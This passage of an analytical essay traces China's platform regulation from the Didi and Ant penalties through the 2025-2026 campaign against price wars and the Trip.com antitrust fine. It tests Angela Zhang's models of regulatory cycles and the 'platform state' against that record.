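The agencies kept pursuing their cases during the easing. On 21 July 2022, two months after Liu's speech, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. It found sixteen violations involving 64.7 billion pieces of personal information, according to the decision translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022). Didi had collected nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million pieces of facial recognition data, and had stored more than 57 million drivers' identity numbers in plain text.

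The CAC dated these violations back to June 2015, when the agency had already existed for a year. The long period without punishment fits Zhang's description of the lenient years. The decision also partly supports her view that the CAC was punishing disobedience, because it accused Didi of refusing regulators' clear requirements and "feigning compliance". But the CAC kept its national security findings secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the security risk contributed to the penalty. Two of the three main laws the CAC cited took effect only after it opened the investigation in July 2021.

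In late 2022 the central leadership said it would support internet companies in driving growth, creating jobs and competing abroad, according to The Star's *Beijing's intervention in Chinese markets, including tech, could strangle 'economic dynamism'* (2024). Didi announced on 16 January 2023 that it could register new users again. Its main app appeared in some Android stores the next day, according to Reuters' *Didi's China ride-hailing app back on some app stores* (2023). It returned to Apple's store that Thursday, according to South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing's main app returns to Apple, Android app stores in China*. Its carpooling app was still missing.

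Ant's penalty came later, on 7 July 2023, when regulators fined it and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income. According to Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023), the central bank's grounds included breaches of corporate governance and consumer protection rules and doing business reserved for banks and insurers. The central bank also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, a service through which users shared one another's medical costs, and to compensate those users. By then Jack Ma had given up control of the company. The official statement, quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2023), said that regulators had corrected most of the problems in platforms' financial businesses and were moving to "normalised supervision". Alibaba had lost more than $600 billion in value since the Ant episode began, according to Fortune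 (2023).

### Zhang's harsher verdict

In her May 2022 column, Zhang called the campaign "clumsy and highly costly", but she expected its replacement to be little better for the industry. She said officials were considering "golden shares" instead, which are stakes of about 1% that let a state investor appoint a director and veto important decisions. Such a director could have stopped a listing like Didi's before the CAC had to intervene.

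Golden shares turned out to be narrower in scope than Zhang had feared. In April 2024 she told The Wire China that they applied only to social media companies, particularly those with short-video apps. The government's representatives dealt mostly with content, and she warned against overstating their power. Ordinary regulation also continued. She told The Edge Singapore that she expected a regulatory "truce" to help share prices, but that "routine enforcement" would go on.

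Her verdict on the campaign as a whole became much harsher. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an early 2024 interview that first appeared in Project Syndicate, she saw "few, if any, positive outcomes". She said the campaign had brought in no new competitors, had apparently entrenched the old ones and had driven investors away from consumer technology. She said the time to act had been a decade earlier, when Alibaba and Tencent were making their acquisitions.

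Zhang judged the campaign more favourably in the 2022 article. She wrote that it seemed to have restored some of the balance between innovation and regulation, and credited it with short-term gains in data security, popular support and independence from Western technology and capital. In 2024 she focused on the drawbacks of several of the same changes. Data rules made business more expensive, especially for small companies. The turn towards chips and other "hard tech" now meant a larger role for the state, and she told The Star that subsidies could lead to overcapacity, as they had in electric cars and solar panels. The point about incumbents was consistent with the 2022 article, where she had already warned that SAMR's merger decisions might entrench them.

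Didi is a partial exception. Its market share fell from 90% before the campaign to 70% between March and August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). Zhang says that Didi and Alibaba lost "a little bit" of market share, which seems to understate Didi's twenty-point fall. But Didi could not register new users during those months, so the figures show the effect of a regulator handicapping one company, not that the market became easier to enter or that Didi's rivals kept their gains after the ban ended.

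Zhang's claims about investment and new companies are harder to check, because she gave no figures for them in these interviews. A fall in venture funding after 2020 would not confirm them, since lockdowns and the property slump also deterred investors. A better test would compare funding for consumer internet start-ups with funding for other Chinese start-ups before and after November 2020. Even this could exaggerate the damage if, as Zhang says, investors moved money from shopping apps to chip companies. Funding for the second group would then rise because funding for the first fell, and the gap between them would be larger than the money lost.

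### Did the campaign's costs end it, or did the slump?

Zhang predicted that the damage done by the campaign would lead to its relaxation. Much of the evidence suggests a simpler cause, which is that the economy was in trouble for other reasons. The Politburo blamed COVID-19 and Ukraine for the economic problems, and property defaults had little to do with platform regulation. The sharing economy provided work for 84 million people in 2020, according to figures from Zhang's book reported by The Star, so a government worried about jobs had good reason to stop frightening the companies behind it. The investor Brock Silvers, quoted in The Edge Singapore, said that China "was forced to do so by economic reality".

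The two explanations are compatible, since Zhang describes China's leaders as adaptable and as giving growth more weight when it is in danger. However, almost any account of a government that cares about growth would predict an easing in spring 2022. Lizhi Liu's theory of strategic nonregulation also predicts it, because it implies that leaders will regulate an industry lightly when they need it.

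The information lag does little to explain this second turn. Share prices are public, so no agency could hide them from the leaders. Newspapers were reporting losses of over $800 billion in early July 2021, yet the first clear signal of relief came eight months later, when several other threats to the economy had appeared. The leaders seem to have known about the financial losses and accepted them for as long as they could. They may have learned more slowly about less visible harms, such as companies that founders decided not to start.

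Zhang's claim that agencies overshoot is better supported. In its March 2022 statement, Liu He's committee demanded predictable rules and prior consultation and threatened to hold officials accountable. The statement would have been unnecessary if the agencies had been coordinating properly, and it came close to admitting that they had been moving markets without thinking about the combined effect. In Zhang's view, the experience made regulators timid. She gave The Wire China the example of the draft video game rules of December 2023. Lawyers had already seen earlier versions, and the regulator apparently wanted an achievement to report before the end of the year, but the market reacted so badly that other agencies had reason to be extremely careful.

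Politics may also have affected the timing. In *High Wire*, Zhang discusses the view of the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette that the campaign gave officials a chance to prove their loyalty and competence before the party congress of October 2022. This would explain why Didi's app returned only after the congress, but not why the Politburo called for an end to the campaign six months before the congress, when officials still had reason to prove themselves.

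The easing was also much slower than the campaign's opening moves against Ant and Didi, which took only days. After the March 2022 signal, the CAC took four months to fine Didi and another six to let it register new users, and Ant's case took almost sixteen months to close. Delayed feedback alone would not explain this difference, because it would slow tightening and easing alike. Zhang's point about agencies guarding their powers fits better. An agency can open an investigation in a day to show loyalty, but closing one without a penalty suggests that the case was a mistake.

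## Zhang's later work and the renewed enforcement, 2024 to 2026

*Agility Over Stability* could explain only the tightening, because Zhang wrote most of it while policy was still tight. She told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that she began her next book, *High Wire*, when clear signs of easing appeared in early 2022, and that the manuscript took another 18 months. By the time it came out in April 2024, she had both the tightening and the easing to explain.

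### The dynamic pyramid

Zhang calls the book's model a dynamic pyramid. It draws on systems theory, which treats the world as a set of interconnected parts. The pyramid is the four-level hierarchy, which produces swings between too little regulation and too much that she calls volatility. These swings can lead to what she calls fragility, where regulators address a real problem so forcefully that the side effects undermine the regulation.

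Most of the book's model, including the information lag, comes from the HAPPY model, and the main addition is fragility. In the 2022 article, the easing was a forecast in the conclusion. In the book, the damage from one phase helps bring on the next, so the model can also explain why policy turns back. But almost any large intervention does some damage, and it is hard to say beforehand how much the leaders will accept.

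In *High Wire*, Zhang applies the model to antitrust, data and labour. Alibaba is her clearest antitrust example. SAMR announced its investigation of the company on Christmas Eve 2020 in a single sentence on its website, which Zhang says it had never done before. Alibaba lost more than $100 billion in value the next trading day, about 36 times the eventual fine. When SAMR imposed the fine, the shares rose 7%. Investors evidently feared the uncertainty more than the penalty, and Zhang thinks SAMR meant to frighten them.

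On labour, Chinese authorities first excused ride-hailing companies from employment contracts, then pressed them in 2021 to treat drivers better, which risked leaving drivers with less work.

Data regulation is more complicated because the CAC's rules on political content have never been lax. Since 2018 the agency has required security assessments of online services that could mobilise public opinion, and it later added rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Zhang told Hendrix that China had been very strict about online speech from the start. The model therefore seems to work best where leaders have to weigh growth against harm, because regulation swings much less where they put control first.

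Zhang also sees fragility in China's technology race with the United States. The government wanted its companies to work on harder technology, but the campaign cut Alibaba's and Tencent's market value by 60% to 75% while American rivals grew with the AI boom. In 2024 she concluded that the gap between the two countries had probably widened. The gap in market value had, but the technical gap is now small. In 2026 she told The Innovator, in *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*, that Chinese AI models were only a few months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

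Yukyung Yeo's review of *High Wire* in *Pacific Affairs* praises the book for showing how far regulation remains decentralised under Xi, with local governments, courts and platforms all taking part. Yeo also thinks the book's model captures the causes of the sudden crackdown. Yeo describes a loop in which lost market confidence becomes a reason for more state intervention. In 2022, however, lost confidence led to the easing, which is closer to Zhang's own version of the loop.

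Yeo has three main objections:

- **The CAC's capacity.** Zhang says the agency is short of resources, but she also calls it a powerful "supra-regulator". Yeo finds this paradoxical. The Didi case suggests that both can be true, since the CAC opened its investigation within two days of the listing and then took more than a year to impose a fine.
- **Self-governance.** Zhang argues that pressure from an authoritarian state can make platforms govern themselves more democratically. Yeo replies that the companies are mainly protecting themselves. This is a fair point about their motives, though users may still gain some say.
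- **American influence.** Zhang expects American caution about regulating AI to make China cautious too. Yeo doubts it, because Xi treats control of the internet as a matter of national security.

### The delivery price war and the cases of 2026

In the summer of 2025, JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba fought a price war over instant delivery of meals and other goods. Alibaba pledged 50 billion yuan in subsidies and Meituan offered free orders, according to Caixin's *China's Tech Price Wars Demand a Smarter Referee* (2025). Such spending can make sense for a platform because low prices attract customers, who attract restaurants, and the platform can later earn the money back from the restaurants. But critics said the companies were by then mostly using subsidies to take existing users from each other. The Chinese policy term for this is involution, meaning price competition so intense that firms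 and suppliers all lose.

The war cost the three companies about 173 billion yuan in profit in 2025, according to CCTV News' *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026). That equalled five years of profit for the whole delivery industry at its peak. Restaurants also paid for the discounts. Beijing Business Today's *叫停“倒贴抢市场” 外卖新规剑指平台内卷* (2026) describes a 42.90 yuan order on which the restaurant covered 27.90 yuan, the platform 14.99 and the customer 0.01.

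SAMR summoned the platforms twice in 2025 and told them to compete reasonably. In December the party's annual economic conference made it a priority for 2026 to "deeply" rectify involution. According to Ma (2026), in *7家平台被罚超35亿，市场监管总局上半年重拳整治“内卷式”竞争*, SAMR responded with 16 special campaigns and a list of 39 expected results. The main actions in 2026 were:

- **January:** SAMR opened an antitrust investigation of Trip.com, the country's largest online travel company. The State Council's competition commission began an inquiry into food delivery.
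- **23 March:** Beijing's market regulator and other agencies summoned 12 platforms, as Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) reported. The cases came from a campaign that used a "negative list" of 49 banned practices.
- **April:** SAMR's penalties on seven platforms over "ghost" takeaways, sold by shops that did not really exist, came to 3.597 billion yuan. Their legal representatives and food safety directors had to pay another 19.7 million yuan.
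- **11 June:** SAMR, the CAC and the railway regulator jointly summoned seven companies that resell train tickets. Beijing's regulator summoned five shopping platforms the same day.
- **17 June:** SAMR published ten draft rules on food delivery subsidies, with a month for comments. As Yin (2026), in *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*, reported, they would stop platforms from forcing merchants into promotions or selling below cost.
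- **18 June:** SAMR announced that Huolala, an app for hiring freight drivers, had cut its commission from about 11% to 9% under the agency's supervision.
- **25 July:** SAMR imposed penalties of 5.179 billion yuan on Trip.com.
- **19 September:** Beijing's regulator announced investigations of Meituan, Alibaba's travel site Fliggy and two other hotel booking platforms.
- **1 December:** The broadcasting regulator started a campaign against vulgar micro-dramas, which are short serials for phones. Xinhua's *China to step up regulation on micro-dramas with vulgar, harmful content* (2026) says that platforms must stop paying people to watch them by the end of the year.

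The Trip.com case shows how much "choose one from two" had changed since Alibaba's fine. The Beijing News' *反垄断亮剑！携程被罚没51亿余元，首破“全网最低价”潜规则* (2026) explains that Trip.com gave its best hotels the most prominent listings in return for exclusivity. The contracts did not mention exclusivity, but account managers demanded it orally, and more than 90% of these hotels complied.

Other hotels could use rival sites but had to give Trip.com the lowest price. Its software monitored those sites and cut the hotels' prices automatically. One hotel said the system had cut a holiday rate from 480 yuan to 130. A lowest-price rule also protects the platform's commission, because a rival that charges hotels less can't attract guests with cheaper rooms.

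| | Alibaba, 2021 | Trip.com, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Exclusive dealing | Exclusive dealing and forced lowest prices |
| Investigation | Less than four months | About six months |
| Fine as a share of domestic sales | 4% | 7.5% |
| Confiscated gains | None | 1.658 billion yuan |
| Total penalty | 18.228 billion yuan | 5.179 billion yuan |

Trip.com promised "thorough self-reflection" and listed 19 corrective measures, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). The food delivery platforms also complied, endorsing the draft subsidy rules almost at once. But a week earlier, Beijing's regulator had complained that Taobao refused to disclose its actual spending on a "10 billion yuan subsidy", according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026).

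The September investigations extended the campaign against forced low prices to smaller booking sites. The regulator is using the laws on unfair competition and e-commerce, although the headline of The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) calls them antitrust cases. Huxiu's *四家酒旅平台被立案* (2026) points out that these laws are easier to use because officials don't have to prove that a company dominates its market. The penalties are much smaller, though, with a maximum fine of 2 million yuan for forcing merchants to sell below cost.

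### Does the cycle fit the new enforcement?

If Zhang's cycle were repeating, regulators would have stayed silent for a long time while the harm grew, and then many agencies would have acted suddenly after a crisis. Parts of the record fit this pattern. SAMR found that Trip.com had dominated its market since 2020, but opened the case only in 2026. Trip.com's penalty alone was almost eight times the total for monopoly cases across the economy in 2025, which Securities Times' *市场监管总局：2025年全年办结市场垄断案件22件 罚没款合计6.53亿元* put at 653 million yuan.

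But the silence did not last very long. SAMR responded to the price war in the summer it broke out, whereas it fined Alibaba more than five years after JD.com's 2015 complaint. The Trip.com case also moved up in steps from local regulators to SAMR. Dai, Cheng and Wang (2026) report in *让平台经济规范向好* that SAMR received many complaints in 2025, and that regulators in Guizhou and Zhengzhou summoned the company that August and September. SAMR took over in January 2026. Local officials evidently did not hide this problem from Beijing until it became a crisis.

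It is also doubtful that the renewed enforcement amounts to a sweep. Chen Lin (2026) reports in *从一张火车票到一份外卖，反垄断执法交出半年答卷* that SAMR's system finished 22 monopoly cases in 2025 and 13 more by July 2026, so the pace hardly changed, although the targets were bigger. Most of the other actions against platforms also came from SAMR or the local market regulators. The three agencies concerned with train tickets acted together, whereas in 2020 and 2021 the PBOC, SAMR and the CAC had each started separate actions.

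Some analysts reached a similar conclusion in June 2026. Frank Chen (2026), in *'Not a crackdown'*, wrote that regulators had ended the quiet approach they had taken since the campaign, making at least four announcements on 11 June alone. Zhu Tian, an economist at the China Europe International Business School, told Chen, "It's not a crackdown", though Zhu understood why investors were worried. On this view, regulators now want to defend market order, and they apply the law to state-owned as well as private firms.

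The analysts are probably right about SAMR's method. It studied the delivery market before drafting rules, asked for comments and named the laws it was using. But it was not more lenient. Trip.com's penalty, including confiscated gains, was 11% of a year's domestic sales, while Alibaba's was 4%.

Regulators could still overreach. The draft delivery rules would require platforms to pay for subsidies with lawful funds "such as" their own operating profits. A new company has no profits, so a strict reading would make it harder for one to challenge the three companies that already dominate delivery.

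Zhang's and Lizhi Liu's accounts don't easily explain how China's leaders responded to slow growth. In 2022 fear of it led them to ease enforcement. In 2026 consumption was weak again, but SAMR argued that price wars were delaying its recovery, so slow growth became a reason to enforce the rules. Zhang can say that her adaptable leaders drew a different conclusion, but then her model can't be used to predict whether they will ease or tighten enforcement. Under strategic nonregulation, we would have expected more patience, unless the leaders no longer expect much growth from cheaper takeaways.

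The enforcement of 2025 and 2026 therefore supports Zhang's account of hierarchy much better than her account of volatility. The leaders named a priority and SAMR produced 16 campaigns, but officials had begun to act before any crisis forced them to. An investor panic or a sharp drop in growth would be a harder test. If enforcement has become steady, it should continue under that pressure. Another abrupt retreat would look a lot like the cycle Zhang describes.

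### The platform state

In her latest work, Zhang gives the state much more credit for knowing what it is doing. In *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* (March 2026), she and her husband S. Alex Yang, who teaches at London Business School, argue that the Chinese state behaves like a platform company. Just as Uber arranges rides without owning most of the cars, the state leaves most ownership to private entrepreneurs but controls the conditions under which they compete.

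Zhang summarises the strategy as "grow, govern, and guard". To grow the market for electric cars, officials gave them free parking and access to busy roads, and some cities organised test drives. The state governs by setting rules and standards and settling conflicts. Once an industry matures, the state guards it by controlling the flow of data, talent, technology and capital abroad.

In this account, the state deliberately lets too many firms enter. Sinica's *The Platform State*, a podcast with Zhang and Yang, mentions more than 140 makers of humanoid robots and says that over 400 makers of electric cars have left the market since 2018. Brutal competition lowers costs and selects the strongest firms. Their profits may be tiny, but the economy gets cheap products and efficient supply chains. When competition goes too far, the state restrains it, as with the campaign against involution and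 the rule that suppliers must be paid within 60 days.

Zhang and Yang describe this overshooting as a strategy from control theory. A cold room warms up faster if the heater runs at full power, even if the temperature briefly passes the target. This works only if someone notices in time to turn the heater down. In Zhang's earlier work, China's leaders often noticed far too late. She told Hendrix that poor information was one of an authoritarian system's biggest weaknesses, but the platform state is supposed to solve that problem by letting private firms compete.

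The two accounts are partly compatible because they involve different kinds of information. Leaders don't need to know which carmaker is best if the market will decide, and a glut of cars soon shows up in prices and bankruptcies. Risky loans and exclusive contracts are easier to hide, so competition can't replace honest reporting about them. In peer-to-peer lending, for example, thousands of firms entered the market and almost none survived.

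They could also both be true at different times. Zhang told The Innovator that the state had improved through "learning by doing", so it might have been slow in 2015 and quicker by 2025. SAMR's faster reaction to the delivery war fits this. But the war is poor evidence that the state overshoots on purpose, because SAMR tried to stop it in its first summer and the companies kept spending.

The two accounts of the hierarchy are harder to reconcile. *Agility Over Stability* says a tightly coupled bureaucracy with few checks made policy swing between extremes. In the 2026 interview, the same features give China the "state capacity" to build industries quickly. Both may be true, but then the platform state should be prone to large mistakes as well as quick successes, and its successes alone can't show how well it works.

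A glut is also too easily called deliberate after the weak firms have gone. Plans written before a boom for when and how the state would thin out the industry would be much better evidence of intent. Without such plans, officials may have encouraged everyone to enter and dealt with the consequences later, which is close to Zhang's original account.

Zhang has applied that story to generative AI. She told Hendrix in 2024 that her book predicts very lax regulation "until something really bad happened", as with consumer technology before 2020. In the 2026 podcast, she and Yang discussed the light touch as part of how the state governs an ecosystem, which makes it sound less like a phase that must end in a crisis. The prediction has held up only in part. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* that a July 2026 rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent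 to withdraw AI companion apps. Xinhua reported in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) that by September the CAC had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content in a campaign against AI misuse, while still promising to foster the industry. Both measures concern AI conversations with users or content published with AI's help. The CAC was never lenient in this area, so the measures do not show that the lenient phase for AI development is over.
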